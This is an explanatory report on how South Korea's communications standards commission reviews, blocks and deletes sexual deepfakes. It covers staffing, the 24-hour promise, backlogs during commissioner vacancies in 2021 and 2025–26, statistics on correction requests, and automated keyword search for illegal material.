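# How South Korea's communications standards commission reviews sexual deepfakes: staff, speed and automated detection

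## How a sexual deepfake gets reviewed and blocked

The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) reviews broadcasts and online content in South Korea, and decides which online material platforms should delete or network operators should block. It has been called the Broadcasting Media and Communications Standards Commission since a government reorganisation in autumn 2025. The material it reviews includes sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos that use a real person's likeness without consent. They fall under "digital sex crime information", a category that also covers secretly filmed material and intimate recordings spread against the subject's will.

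### The commission and the media regulator

A 2008 law created the commission and gave it nine commissioners. The president appointed all nine, but the Speaker of the National Assembly nominated three of them and the parliamentary committee in charge of communications nominated another three. Because appointments depend on the political parties, a dispute between them can leave the commission with nobody to decide cases.

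Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Korea Communications Standards Commission*, a short reference entry, describes the commission as an independent statutory regulator, but the commission has preferred to call itself a private body. When new commissioners presented their programme in 2021, one of their main aims was to strengthen its status as an "independent private review body", as Cha reported in *Korea Communications Standards Commission to "Improve Laws to Prevent Vacancy Periods*. The label puts some distance between the government and decisions about what people may publish. The commission is still involved in politics, and its chair, Ko Kwang-heon, presented its work to a National Assembly committee in October 2026, as 곽 (2026), in *[포토] 업무보고하는 고광헌 방송미디어통신심의위원회 위원장*, recorded.

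The commission, not the media regulator, reviews individual videos. Readers of Korean news in English easily confuse the two. The regulator, called the Korea Communications Commission until October 2025 and now the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission, is a government agency that supervises broadcasters and platforms. The president fills two of its seven seats and the parties recommend people for the rest, according to 최 (2026), in *[ET톡] 방미통위의 빈 의자*. The regulator also publishes platforms' yearly reports on illegal sexual material. Naver, Google, Kakao and other companies deleted or blocked about 140,000 items in 2025, according to 박 (2026), in *지난해 성착취물 불법동영상 14만건 삭제됐다*.

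Both bodies got their present names from the same reform, the Act on the Establishment of the Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission. The National Assembly passed it on 27 September 2025 by 176 votes to 1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Passes Bill to Abolish Korea Communications Commission*. The new media regulator started on 1 October, with seven members instead of five and some duties taken over from the science ministry, according to MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025). The old regulator's chair, who automatically lost the post, challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court took up the petition that month, according to Financial News' *Lee Jin-sook's Constitutional Petition Against 'KMCC Establishment Act' to Be Formally Reviewed* (2025).

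Published sources disagree on when the standards commission was launched. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's policy foundation in Gyeonggi Province, uses the commission's old name for its work up to September 2025 and the new name after that, which fits a launch on 1 October. 이데일리's *마약·도박 불법정보, '전자심의'로 신속 차단한다* (2026) puts the launch in July 2026, but the renamed body must have begun work earlier because it reported tens of thousands of decisions for the first half of that year. Some of the confusion may come from the gap between founding an agency and appointing its members. The Asia Business Daily reported that the media regulator had existed in law for half a year before it reached a quorum and began full operations in April 2026.

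### From report to decision

The commission acts on sexual deepfakes under Article 44-7 of the Network Act, Korea's main statute on online services. The article bans circulating unlawful information, including obscene images and video that someone distributes or openly displays.

Suppose someone puts a student's face on a pornographic clip and posts it to an overseas site. The commission learns of it from a report or from a monitor, a worker who searches sites and social media for illegal content. Someone other than the victim can make the report. 백 and 박 advise people who come across such a video of an acquaintance to get advice from a support centre or report it to the police or the commission, and not to tell the victim. Victims describe repeated messages asking "is this you?" as one of the worst parts of the experience. Since a legal change in October 2024, police must ask the commission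 to get sexual exploitation material of children or teenagers deleted.

When someone reports a suspected deepfake or a monitor finds one, staff save evidence of what is at the address, since the post can move or vanish before anyone rules on it. To prepare the case for the commissioners, they have to show that the face belongs to a real person and that the sexual content is fake. How hard that is depends a good deal on who the person is. The most common sexual deepfakes in the commission's caseload use Korean celebrities such as pop idols, whom a monitor can recognise at once. A monitor who finds an unknown student's face has much less information to work with unless the student or someone who knows them has reported it.

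Handovers between units can cause delays at this stage. Until the end of August 2026, the commission split the work on digital sex crime reports between units. A reorganisation then gave one team everything from receiving the report to the emergency response (박, 2026, *방미심위, 디지털성범죄·마약·도박 '전자심의' 전담 조직 만든다*). The stated purpose was to stop material spreading and to help victims sooner, so the commission evidently thought the old division of work had been slowing it down.

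Before the commissioners act, staff can send the platform a self-regulation request, an informal message asking it to take the video down voluntarily. This is the quickest tool when the company is willing, because it requires no vote and no finding that the content is illegal. Platforms took 18,643 such voluntary measures in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the figure for the year before, according to 박 (2026), in *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단*. The commission says it wants to use these requests more so that deletion comes before review.

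The outcome depends on who runs the site. In August 2021 the KCSC dealt with 52 items on illegal and pornographic sites abroad, mostly sexual recordings of recognisable people that others had spread without consent. It had already asked several times for voluntary deletion, without success. Kim reported in *KCSC's First Task After Official Launch* that the commissioners then decided to block access. A site whose business is this sort of material can ignore a request without consequence, and people can watch and copy the video while the commission waits for an answer.

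Commissioners make the formal decision. In the period 백 and 박 describe, which runs up to September 2025, a Digital Sex Crime Review Subcommittee handled these cases. It checked the material against the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, where Article 14 covers illegal filming and distribution and Article 14-2 covers fake sexual videos. It was also responsible for comparable violations of a person's right to their own image, and for posts that reveal a victim's identity.

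That last part of the remit leaves the subcommittee room to act on some posts that the criminal law does not cover. If someone posts a student's ordinary photo and personal details next to a sex video of a different person, so that viewers assume the two are the same, Article 14-2 does not apply because nobody has merged the images. 백 and 박 argue that the offence as written also misses images that an AI model generates to resemble a particular person without using an original photo or video.

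Commissioners can reach the decision in two ways. In a face-to-face review they meet, discuss the case and vote. In an electronic review they go through the files and decide in an online system, without a meeting, so a case that is ready at night or at a weekend need not wait for the next session. The KCSC was already using the electronic route for urgent cases in 2021, when it said it would extend it to gambling and drugs. The August 2026 reorganisation drew the line by type of content:

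| Type of content | How commissioners decide |
| --- | --- |
| Digital sex crime information, including sexual deepfakes | Electronic review |
| Gambling, illegal finance, copyright infringement | Electronic review |
| Drugs, content that encourages suicide | Electronic review |
| Defamation, harmful but lawful content and other general cases | Face-to-face review |

The rationale for reviewing sexual deepfakes electronically is that they are usually easy to recognize, whereas deciding whether a post is defamatory takes discussion. Electronic review removes the need for a meeting, but it still requires commissioners. When the political parties could not agree on appointments in 2021, cases piled up for more than six months.

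From 2018 to August 2020, the KCSC reviewed 68,172 digital sex crime cases, and 67,939 of them ended in some corrective action, according to Koo's *Blocking Domestic Access to Similar N-Banbang Sites Is Only a Temporary Measure*. Only about one in 300 did not. This suggests that the commissioners' vote seldom changed the outcome, and that for most victims the formal review mainly added time. It doesn't prove that the vote was a formality, since staff had presumably weeded out the weak cases beforehand.

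The National Assembly's research service would go further and have platforms handle illegal content first, with the state supervising them afterwards. It proposed this in a September 2026 report, summarised in 서 (2026), *입법조사처 "7·7 정통망법, 표현의 자유 위축 우려…별도 온라인 안전법 필요"*. The service worried mainly that the revised Network Act, in force since 7 July 2026, may chill free expression, but it also warned that platforms already lack proper checks against deleting too much. That is a serious objection to letting platforms decide first on defamation or political speech. It has much less force for sexual deepfakes, where an over-cautious platform does far less damage than a slow one.

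### Why a correction request is not a removal

If the commissioners find against the video, they issue a correction request, a formal decision that asks a platform or network operator to delete the content or block access to it. The commission cannot delete anything itself, so it sends the request to whichever company can act. The next step depends mostly on where the server is.

When a Korean company hosts the video, it can delete the file. When the file is on a foreign server and the site ignores a request to delete it, Korean internet providers block the address for their customers at the commission's request. People outside Korea can still watch the video, and so can anyone in Korea who uses a virtual private network, a service that routes a connection through another country.

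Nearly all of the KCSC's corrective actions in those years were access blocks. Of the 67,939 actions up to August 2020, 67,791 blocked access to material on foreign servers and 148 deleted material from servers in Korea. Deletions made up 0.2% of all 68,172 cases reviewed. Heo Eun-ah, the opposition lawmaker who obtained the data, called blocking a stopgap. The KCSC replied that most of this material is hosted abroad, that foreign companies are not subject to Korean law, and that it urgently needed a way to work with them.

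Both had a point. A block helps a student whose classmates are the most likely audience, since most of them will be browsing from Korea and many won't bother to get around it. But it does nothing about copies, and it leaves the original online for anyone to repost.

Recent figures do not separate deletion from blocking. In the first half of 2026 the commission decided on 33,869 correction requests, of which 18,604 concerned illegal filming, 15,179 sexual deepfakes and 86 other material. (박 gives 16,179 for the deepfakes, but only 15,179 fits both the total and the stated share of 44.8%.) The article's headline describes all 33,869 as deleted or blocked, but they are requests to delete or block. The proportion of actual deletions may well have risen since 2020, especially if one adds the voluntary measures. These informal requests can achieve more than formal ones because they can get a file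 removed from a foreign platform for viewers everywhere.

The commission also uses correction requests against the tools that make deepfakes. In August 2026 it had access blocked to 64 AI sites that generate pornography or deepfakes, some of them from photos of real people, according to 이데일리's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026). Blocking suits these sites better than it suits individual deepfakes, because the aim is to keep users in Korea away from a service rather than to remove a particular file.

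A request to delete a video sometimes has to identify the person in it, so even a platform that cooperates can harm victims if it shares that information. In September 2026 it emerged that Google had passed victims' information from deletion requests to an outside organisation, and that the information had then appeared on a public website. *구글서 디지털성범죄 피해정보 유출…방미심위 국제 공조* (박, 2026) reported that the commission was working with international bodies and foreign platforms to have those pages deleted or blocked.

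Most or all of this procedure already existed when sexual deepfakes became a national crisis in 2024. Cases at Seoul National University and Inha University drew attention first, and by late summer pupils were finding fakes of themselves made by other pupils. The education ministry counted 617 victims in schools between January and 6 September, 588 of them students. The KCSC's correction requests against sexual deepfakes rose from 7,187 in 2023 to 23,107 in 2024, though some of the increase probably reflects more intensive searching. In August 2024, at the height of the pressure, the KCSC promised to act on such videos within 24 hours.

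## Extra staff and the 24-hour promise

Ryu Hee-rim, who then chaired the KCSC, announced the 24-hour target at a plenary meeting on 28 August 2024. It was one part of a plan, which The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7... In Consultation with Platforms"* set out:

- Counsellors on the commission's 1377 hotline would take reports of sexual deepfakes and advise callers at any hour, every day of the year. The commission had put a reporting banner on its homepage the day before.
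- The commission would more than double the number of monitors searching Telegram and other major social networks.
- It would make more use of electronic review and send correction requests fast enough for deletion or blocking to happen within 24 hours.
- It would refer malicious distributors to the police immediately.

The KCSC could staff a phone line at night and pass cases to the police on its own authority. The 24-hour target was harder to meet because it depended on platforms and network operators, so Ryu also wanted a standing council with the big portals and with Telegram, Facebook, X, Instagram and YouTube, where the commission would press for voluntary removal. In early September, the head of the KCSC's digital sex crime bureau, Lee Dong-su, told a National Assembly forum that the commission was preparing letters to 11 global operators, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC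 to Discuss Measures Against Deepfake Sex Crimes with Global Platforms*. By January 2025, the KCSC had a direct channel to Telegram.

Ryu signed a separate agreement with Seoul's mayor, Oh Se-hoon, on the afternoon of the announcement. Until then, the city's support centre for victims had to submit evidence each time it asked the KCSC to get a video deleted. The two sides linked their systems so that the centre could send many cases at once, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul City and Korea Communications Standards Commission Jointly Respond to Deepfake*. This hotline, as they called it, also had a 24-hour target for reported videos that had spread from closed chat groups to pornographic sites or other social networks. Seoul also opened a chat room where two support officers explained how to report a video and collect evidence.

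### Monitors, reviewers and money

Ryu promised to double the number of monitors but did not say how many there already were, so the promise is hard to check. At the September forum, eight days after the announcement, Shin Young-gyu, a director at the media regulator, said that the KCSC did not have enough people for monitoring and that doubling them would make prompt processing possible. Shin still treated the doubling as something to hope for.

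When the KCSC reported its first results in January 2025, it said it needed more public money to set up a special committee on digital sex crime and hire specialised staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Measures Against Deepfake Sexual Crime Videos Lead to 2.5x Increase*. The article mentions neither a sum nor any new posts. There seems to be no public record of what the government granted in response, or of whether the extra monitors were new hires, transfers or temporary workers. The plan referred to "internal monitors", which suggests that the commission reassigned existing staff, though it has not confirmed this.

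The best staffing figures come from data that the KCSC gave the lawmaker Cho Incheol in September 2025. The team dedicated to reviewing digital sex crime information had eight people in 2021 and nine in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Up Twelvefold... Monitoring Staff Remain Stagnant*. The headline refers to monitoring staff, but the numbers are for reviewers, and the article has no figures for the years between. The KCSC could therefore have doubled its monitors, who would have sent far more material to a review team that had barely grown.

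At the forum, Shin had pointed victims to the media regulator's counselling service, the Online Damage 365 Center. Less than three weeks later, in autumn 2024, Daum News' *Call center for digital crimes hit with 20% budget cut* (2024) reported that the budget line that pays for the centre would fall from 1.15 billion won to 921 million won (about $690,000) in 2025. These figures don't cover the commission's own budget, but the cut suggests that public alarm had not yet influenced the people allocating money.

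Two years after Ryu's announcement, the renamed commission still only aimed to add staff. When it reorganised in August 2026, it said it would expand its organisation and workforce in future, 박 reported. The reorganisation also made the digital sex crime bureau responsible for the other kinds of content under electronic review.

Correction requests for sexual deepfakes rose from 239 per reviewer in 2021 to between 2,570 and 2,890 in 2024, assuming a team of eight or nine. In the first eight months of 2025, there were 1,756 per reviewer. Cases per monitor can't be calculated without a count of monitors.

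Deepfakes are only part of these reviewers' work. Across all digital sex crime information, the KCSC reviewed an average of 136 cases a day in 2020 and 347 in 2024. With nine reviewers, 347 cases is about 39 each, or one every 12 minutes of an eight-hour day. That may be manageable for a batch of celebrity fakes from one site, but it leaves little time for cases where someone has to identify an unknown student.

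### Correction requests before and after the plan

The commission's main evidence that the plan worked is the number of correction requests. It issued 1,519 for sexual deepfakes in August 2024 and an average of 3,789 a month from September to December, about 2.5 times as many. August was already busier than the months before it. Subtracting these figures from the 2024 total of 23,107 leaves about 6,430 requests for January to July, or 919 a month, roughly a quarter of the September to December average.

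| Period | Correction requests for sexual deepfakes | Monthly average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 1,913 | 159 |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 298 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 599 |
| January to July 2024 | about 6,430 | 919 |
| August 2024 | 1,519 | 1,519 |
| September to December 2024 | about 15,160 | 3,789 |
| January to March 2025 | 9,443 | 3,148 |
| April to August 2025 | 6,365 | 1,273 |

The 9,443 cases for early 2025 are probably correction requests that the KCSC issued. MLex's *AI evolution leads to surge in deepfake sex-crime video cases* (2025) instead describes them as removal requests that the KCSC "received", up from 3,541 a year earlier. But the monthly rate is close to that of the preceding autumn, and the 3,541 fits comfortably within the correction requests for January to July 2024. If the 9,443 were incoming reports, the last two rows of the table would be wrong, though their combined total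 of 15,808 would still be correct.

English-language coverage has confused the two elsewhere. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives the same numbers for 2021 to 2023 as the correction request data, but calls them cases received for review. 유's Korean report, *끊이지 않는 딥페이크 성범죄물…8개월만에 작년 심의 건수 추월* (2026), counts them as reviews. The Korea Herald's 2024 figure is 23,109, two more than in Cho's data. The difference might be two cases that did not end in a correction request, or it might come from a later revision.

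The Korea Herald's main finding was that the 17,378 cases from January to August 2026 already exceeded the 15,808 for all of 2025. But 15,808 is also Cho's figure for January to August 2025. Either someone mistook an eight-month count for a full year, or the commission issued no correction requests for sexual deepfakes in the last four months of 2025. The second is quite possible, since a September 2025 ZDNet Korea headline, listed under 박's article, said the KCSC had been unable to act on more than 7,000 digital sex crime reports. Either way, the 9.9% increase compares the same eight months of each year, which is much less dramatic than eight months exceeding a full year's total.

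If decisions did stop that autumn, the 2026 count may also include cases left over from 2025. The commission decided on 15,179 correction requests for deepfakes in the first half of 2026. If the two counts use the same definition, that leaves about 2,200 for July and August, or about 1,100 a month, which is less than a third of the rate in autumn 2024.

### More deepfakes or more searching?

In its statement on early 2025, the KCSC said that the rapid progress of AI and its own crackdown since 2023 had both contributed to the rise.

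Outside figures also suggest that the number of deepfakes rose, but they differ on how much. 백 and 박 give 180 police reports of deepfake sex crime for 2023 and 964 for 2024 up to 25 October, already more than five times as many. Complaints to public platforms rose much less, from 30 a month in 2023 to 50 a month in the first ten months of 2024, according to *Complaints on deepfake sex crimes surge in South Korea* (Ahn, 2024). Both measures are imperfect, because publicity makes victims more willing to go to the police, and the complaints include calls for harsher sentences and better education. Correction requests roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024, a larger rise than in complaints but a smaller one than in police reports.

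The timing suggests that searching contributed more than any increase in posting to the higher count in autumn 2024. The police, schools and newspapers had just started looking for deepfakes, so monitors probably found more because they searched harder, and frightened students and parents probably reported more. It is unlikely that people began posting several times as many at the same moment. A monitor looking for fakes of pop idols on a foreign pornography site can probably collect a great many addresses in a day, so the count can rise steeply without much change for a student waiting for action on a single video.

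Faster review can raise the yearly count only by clearing cases that were already waiting. After that, the count depends on how many cases come in. A backlog could explain a busy September, but probably not seven months at more than 3,000 cases a month.

The KCSC's correction requests for other digital sex crime information also rose, by nearly a fifth, from 2023 to 2024, so the extra deepfake requests did not come from neglecting other victims. Deepfakes made up 10.7% of all its correction requests for digital sex crime information in 2023 and 24.5% in 2024, according to 백 and 박. Those shares imply totals of about 67,000 and 94,000 requests.

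The drop in 2025 is further evidence that the count depends more on the commission's activity than on the number of deepfakes online. The monthly average fell by 60% from the first quarter to the following five months. Platforms also reported 22.2% fewer deletions and blocks of illegal sexual footage that year, which the government credited to its preventive measures, according to Kim (2026) in *Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases*. Even if this decrease reflects a real decline in such material, it is far too small to explain the 60% fall.

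Cho read the numbers differently, arguing that overwork made delays inevitable and that the commission urgently needed more staff and money. At the September 2024 forum, Lee Kyung-hwa, who heads a parents' group that monitors online harms, had questioned whether rapid processing was producing results that satisfied users. The number of correction requests is not enough to settle this, because a video blocked after an hour counts the same as one blocked after three months.

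### What happened within 24 hours

The commission does not appear to have published an average or median time from report to decision, or from decision to blocking. In its January 2025 results, as reported by The Asia Business Daily, it measured the plan by the number of correction requests and did not say what share of cases met the deadline.

Even the meaning of the deadline is unclear. Ryu spoke of deletion or blocking within 24 hours. But according to An Na-hyun, who leads a team at a support centre for victims in Busan, the KCSC's response team decides within 24 hours whether to block an address, and the block itself can take much longer. Her account appears in *디지털 환경에서의 아동·청소년 권리 보장을 위한 정책토론회* (2025), the proceedings of a National Assembly forum. If that is how the deadline works, the KCSC could keep its promise while a video stayed up for weeks.

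An also reported what seems to be the only public measurement of outcomes. In May 2025 the Busan centre asked the KCSC to block about 60 addresses, and a month later Korean users could no longer reach just two of them. The sample is small and comes from one centre, so other centres may have fared better, and An did not separate deepfakes from other sexual material. Still, if the 24-hour target had been working as Ryu described, nearly all of those addresses should have been blocked within a day or two.

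Some of the delay came before the review. According to An, the KCSC asked for the victim's real name and identity document, which took considerable time and worried victims who feared another leak. Seoul's hotline was meant to cut such paperwork, but the Busan centre seems to have had no similar arrangement. Seoul later cut the time from detecting a video to reporting it for deletion from three hours to six minutes, according to Seoul City's *AI가 온라인상 성착취영상 찾아내 삭제 신고까지 6분* (2025). That time does not include the commission's decision or the platform's response.

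Two other speakers at the Busan team leader's forum wanted the law to set deadlines. Hwang Young-gi, who chairs the children's charity ChildFund Korea, pointed out that the American rule gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent, while Korean law only requires them to act "without delay". Jeon Yun-jeong of the National Assembly's research service proposed a 24-hour limit for the commission's whole process, from review to completed deletion and follow-up monitoring.

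Jeon's proposal is closer to what victims thought they had been promised, but a deadline alone cannot make a foreign site comply if it ignores Korean law. The national support centre for victims made 938,651 deletion requests between 2020 and June 2024, and 29% had not led to deletion. Jeon attributed this mainly to foreign servers and uncooperative companies. A deadline for blocking access within Korea would be easier to enforce, since the network operators are Korean.

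An blamed the Busan delays on the step after the decision, because the KCSC had no clear legal power to force network operators to block an address. That may be right, but the decisions had probably slowed too. The Busan centre sent its 60 addresses in the spring when correction requests for deepfakes fell from over 3,000 a month to fewer than 1,300. Monitors and reviewers could not issue these requests without commissioners.

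## Review without commissioners and the 2026 backlog

The commission's staff stay in their jobs when the commissioners' three-year terms end. They can keep taking reports, searching sites and preparing cases, but only commissioners can decide on a correction request, so prepared cases pile up while the seats are empty.

### The 2021 vacancy

The previous commissioners' terms ended in late January 2021. Cha reports in *Amid Flood of Digital Sex Crimes... Broadcasting Review Committee 5th Term Delayed* that the opposition People Power Party refused to recommend anyone until the presidential office disclosed its own candidates, a demand the ruling party called unprecedented. Meanwhile, the KCSC's staff collected evidence, worked out which laws each post seemed to break and consulted an advisory committee so the cases would be ready for new commissioners.

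They also sent self-regulation requests about clearly illegal material. Between 30 January and 6 May, these led to 6,806 deletions and blocks, of which 3,635 concerned digital sex crime information. So victims could still get a video deleted or blocked during the vacancy if the platform cooperated.

Everything else waited, and about 70,000 online cases were pending at the end of March, according to Cha in *Controversy Over the Delayed Launch of the 5th Term*. By 26 July, when the new commissioners first met, there were 158,993, and broadcasting cases brought the total to 168,389. Only 7,608 of these were digital sex crime cases, according to Cha in *5th Term Broadcast Communications Commission's First Meeting... 168,000 Pending Agenda Items*, but the commissioners singled them out as the most urgent.

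The KCSC was able to start work with only seven of its nine seats filled and six members attending. Its digital sex crime subcommittee announced its first decisions about two weeks later, on 10 August. Cha's *'7.5-Month Gap' Broadcast Communications Review Committee, Solution for Late Launch* gives a later count of 8,921 for the digital sex crime backlog. The previous commissioners had also started about seven months late and had faced some 170,000 cases.

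### When review stopped in 2025

The next interruption is harder to date. Ryu Hee-rim was no longer chair by 28 July 2025, when Financial News published *Police Forward Former Broadcasting Commission Chair Ryu Hee-rim to Prosecution* (2025). The drop in correction requests for sexual deepfakes is a better clue, because the total for April to August 2025 equals only about two months of requests at the first-quarter rate.

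The KCSC probably worked normally until about the end of May and then stopped. That would also explain why the eight-month and full-year counts for 2025 are the same. A gradual slowdown over the summer is possible, but only if decisions had ended by September.

If so, many of the 60 addresses from the Busan victims' centre could have reached the KCSC just as decisions were ending.

Ryu's departure probably started the interruption, and the government reorganisation that autumn prolonged it. Ko Kwang-heon's term as a commissioner began on 29 December, three months after the reorganisation. The commissioners chose Ko as their candidate for chair on 12 March 2026, a National Assembly committee held a confirmation hearing on 1 April, and President Lee Jae-myung approved the appointment on 14 April, according to Asia Economy's *Koh Kwangheon, Inaugural Chairman of the Broadcast Media and Communications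 Review Committee* (2026). The commission formed its digital sex crime subcommittee around the same time.

The commission had enough members to choose a candidate for chair in March, but victims waited another month for review to restart. The commission may have wanted to wait until the chair was confirmed. In 2021 the National Assembly's research service advised caution about introducing confirmation hearings for the chair because it was concerned about the commission's independence, not delay.

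The media regulator held no plenary meeting until 10 April (DigitalToday, 2026), but its own gap did not delay these cases.

If review stopped at the end of May 2025, the interruption lasted ten and a half months. Assuming cases arrived at a steady rate, those needing a formal decision waited more than five months on average, and the oldest waited most of a year. Even if review continued until September, the interruption lasted about seven months.

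### Clearing 69,126 cases in five weeks

On 19 May 2026 the commission announced that it had processed all the digital sex crime cases left over from the interruption. DigitalToday gave this breakdown:

| How the commission handled the cases | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Self-regulation requests | 47,165 |
| Correction requests for illegal filming | 11,338 |
| Correction requests for sexual deepfakes | 10,567 |
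| Other correction requests | 56 |
| Total | 69,126 |

The commission started with the 47,165 cases where the material was clearly illegal and victims needed urgent help, and asked overseas platforms to remove it voluntarily. Commissioners reviewed the other 21,961 cases in daily electronic reviews, including on public holidays, and in two in-person meetings.

The commission put its average pace at about 900 cases a day, but 21,961 cases over 35 days is 627 a day. Dividing by the 25 weekdays in the period gives 878, so the commission may have left out weekends. Or formal review may have begun about ten days in, after staff had dealt with the self-regulation cases. The 900 can't refer to the whole backlog, which would average nearly 2,000 a day.

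Even 627 a day is well above the 347 that the KCSC averaged in 2024. Staff had months to prepare the files, which must have helped. Still, a commissioner who spent 30 seconds on each of 900 cases a day would need seven and a half hours. All 21,961 cases ended in a correction request. At the rejection rate from 2018 to 2020, about 75 would not have. Commissioners were probably approving the staff's recommendations with little scrutiny. That is defensible for obvious sexual deepfakes, but it means that victims waited months for a decision that took very little time.

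The formal part of this backlog was almost three times the 7,608 cases of July 2021. This comparison is fairer than one using the full 69,126, because the 2021 figure seems to leave out cases that platforms had already dealt with voluntarily.

### What "processed" means

It is unclear how many of the 47,165 self-regulation cases led to removal. The commission described them as voluntary removals, but it reported only 18,643 voluntary measures by platforms for the whole first half of 2026. If both figures cover the same kind of action, they can't both be counts of removals made in those six months.

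Perhaps the larger figure counts requests, and platforms acted on fewer than half of them. Koo reports in *Over 7,000 Sexual Crime Reports Posted on Overseas Platforms* that in early 2020, major overseas platforms deleted only about 30% of the digital sex crime content that the KCSC asked them to remove. At that rate, 47,165 requests would have led to about 14,000 deletions.

Alternatively, staff may have sent many of the requests in 2025, while there were no commissioners, as they did in 2021. That would be better for victims, since some of the material would have come down months earlier. It would also mean the commission did much less of the work in those five weeks than the announcement implied.

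The 21,961 correction requests are also uncertain, because the published breakdown does not separate deletions from access blocks. Six days after the announcement, the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said that people could still reach more than 70% of digital sex crime material by bypassing the blocks, as Asia Economy's *Kang Hoon-sik* (2026) reported. Kang called the government's measures stopgaps and ordered a task force in the presidential office.

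The clearance also distorts the yearly statistics. Its 10,567 correction requests for sexual deepfakes make up 61% of the 17,378 cases that The Korea Herald reported for January to August 2026. If the commission decided nothing before mid-April, the pace fell from about 300 a day during the clearance to 110 a day for the rest of June and 35 a day in July and August. The higher total for 2026 is therefore poor evidence that deepfakes became more common that year.

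### The August reorganisation

The reorganisation of 31 August 2026 widened electronic review, put one team in charge of digital sex crime reports, and moved the commission's dealings with foreign agencies and global platforms into one International Cooperation Centre, 박 reported. The new centre could matter as much to victims as the new review bureau, because much depends on whether foreign platforms cooperate.

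None of this would have prevented the backlog, which built up because there had been no working commission since 2025. Commissioners already decided sexual deepfake cases electronically, and they needed only two meetings during the clearance.

박 recorded no objections to the wider use of electronic review, but two of Ko's aims may conflict. In the inaugural address on 16 April, Ko promised both more electronic review and "sufficient deliberation and discussion". Some of the newly included cases may need that discussion, because a post about suicide can be a plea for help and a copyright claim can be open to real dispute. The commission addresses this by sorting cases by type. That works well for sexual deepfakes, but it relies on staff noticing when a case in a fast category is not straightforward.

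### Proposals to prevent another vacancy

After the 2021 gap, Kim Yeo-ra of the National Assembly's research service set out two possible changes to the law, Cha reported. One would keep commissioners in office after their terms expire until successors arrive. The other would let someone who fills a vacancy serve beyond the end of the predecessor's term. The KCSC also wanted legal changes and included them in its programme, according to Asia Economy.

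The first proposal would have dealt directly with the problem in 2021, when the commissioners' terms ran out and the parties could not agree on successors. It would not necessarily help when a commissioner resigns or a reform replaces the whole body, and it could encourage a party that likes the existing commissioners to delay new appointments. The second proposal would gradually stagger the terms so that fewer seats fell vacant at once, but only if some commissioners left early.

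Neither seems to have been in place to prevent the 2025–26 interruption. The National Assembly passed a different amendment on 29 January 2026 to speed up the takedown of illegal information. It took effect on 19 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. But the commission had not yet restarted its digital sex crime reviews, so victims could not benefit until April at the earliest.

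### Acting against whole sites

The government's other plans for 2026 target the sites that host the material. On 6 May the gender equality ministry, the media regulator and the police launched an eight-person joint support team. The ministry said the team would have telecom operators quickly block clearly illegal recordings and would step in directly in urgent cases with many victims (Kim, 2026, *Even after deletion, it went back up*).

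This comes close to blocking before review and addresses the delay the Busan centre had complained about. But Kim reported no new power to compel operators and no exemption from the commission's review, so it is unclear how much time the arrangement saves. The ministry also acknowledged that the authorities had almost never punished a site for refusing to delete material, although penalties already existed.

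A larger government plan followed on 20 August. It would let investigators lawfully hack into sites to delete material and collect evidence, and would make it a crime to open a site for sexually exploitative material. The government also wanted to ban advertising on these sites and report uncooperative overseas sites to the US Federal Trade Commission, according to The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to allow lawful hacking by investigators*. 박 reported that the government would also freeze operators' accounts.

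The scale of the problem is a good reason to go after sites. The authorities had found 6,683 active sites with illegally filmed material, and estimated that 1,316 Korean-language sites held 2.15 million videos of Korean victims. The commission's whole backlog equaled about 3% of that number of videos. Since 2021 the police had acted against only 126 sites. People in Korea could still open 3,832 illegal sites, according to 송 (2026), in *[종합] 불법사이트 3832개 국내서 버젓이 접속…정부, 20명 전담수사팀 가동*, and the government planned to use AI to find blocked sites that had moved to new addresses.

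Many of these measures were still plans when the government announced them:

| Measure | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Amendment to speed up takedowns | In force since 19 February 2026 |
| Joint support team | Launched on 6 May 2026 |
| Fast blocking through telecom operators | Announced in May as part of the team's work |
| Wider electronic review | In operation since 31 August 2026 |
| Investigation team of 20 people | Planned for the second half of 2026 |
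| Lawful hacking and the new offence of opening a site | Proposed in August; require legislation |
| Advertising ban and account freezes | Proposed in August |

Critics said in late August that the government's measures still did too little to help victims recover, 박 reported for the news site Pressian. Shutting down a site can stop further harm, but it does not make up for the months a video was online while nobody had the authority to order it blocked.

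## Automated search and AI tools

The commission has software that searches for illegal sexual material day and night, and it can run even when there are no commissioners to decide on what it finds. The commission also plans to use AI. Searching for material, detecting deepfakes and deleting content faster are different tasks, though government announcements tend to present them as one improvement. The commission has described automating only the search.

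### Four separate tasks

When a sexual deepfake of a student appears on an overseas site, someone has to find the page before it can be blocked. It then helps to know whether the video is a copy of footage already on file and whether the images are synthetic. Finally, commissioners have to decide whether the video is illegal.

| Task | Who had automated it by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Finding candidate material | The commission, with keyword searches; the national support centre for victims, with keywords and AI |
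| Matching known footage | Platforms, using the media regulator's database; the support centre, which compares similar images |
| Judging whether an image is synthetic | The support centre |
| Deciding whether it is illegal | Nobody; commissioners still decide |

Platforms match files by turning each one into a code and comparing it with the codes of known illegal footage. In early 2024 a spokesperson for the media regulator said about 95% of what this technology had filtered out was illegal, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KCC will spend $355 million to crack down on 'digital sex crime'*. So about one filtered file in 20 was a false alarm. The 95% figure does not measure how much illegal footage the technology missed.

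Matching works well for finding reposts of videos already in the database, but it cannot detect a new deepfake because there is no earlier copy to compare it with.

### How the keyword system works

The commission described its own software in May 2026, when it announced that it had cleared the backlog. DigitalToday reported these steps:

1. A virtual PC, which is a simulated computer running on a server, connects to a target site.
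2. It searches the site for keywords, 24 hours a day.
3. It collects and stores what it finds, and captures the screen.
4. It passes the material to the review system through a direct link.

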